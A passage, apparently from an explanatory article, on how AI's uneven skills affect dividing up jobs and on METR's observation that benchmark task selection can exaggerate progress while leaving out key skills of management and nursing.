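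People don't have to wait for that. If the person in the example takes over the tenth step, the two together also complete 82% of jobs. *On Jaggedness* predicts that employers will divide up jobs this way where they can. Dividing the work is much harder in fields such as nursing, where one conversation with a patient may involve medical knowledge, observation and comfort.

The available tests probably also exaggerate how quickly AI's weakest skills are improving. METR explains that most benchmark designers choose tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two. Tests chosen this way would show rapid progress even if AI were hardly improving at other kinds of work. In 2025, METR noted that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States were management and nursing, and that the benchmarks it had examined left out most of the key skills in both.
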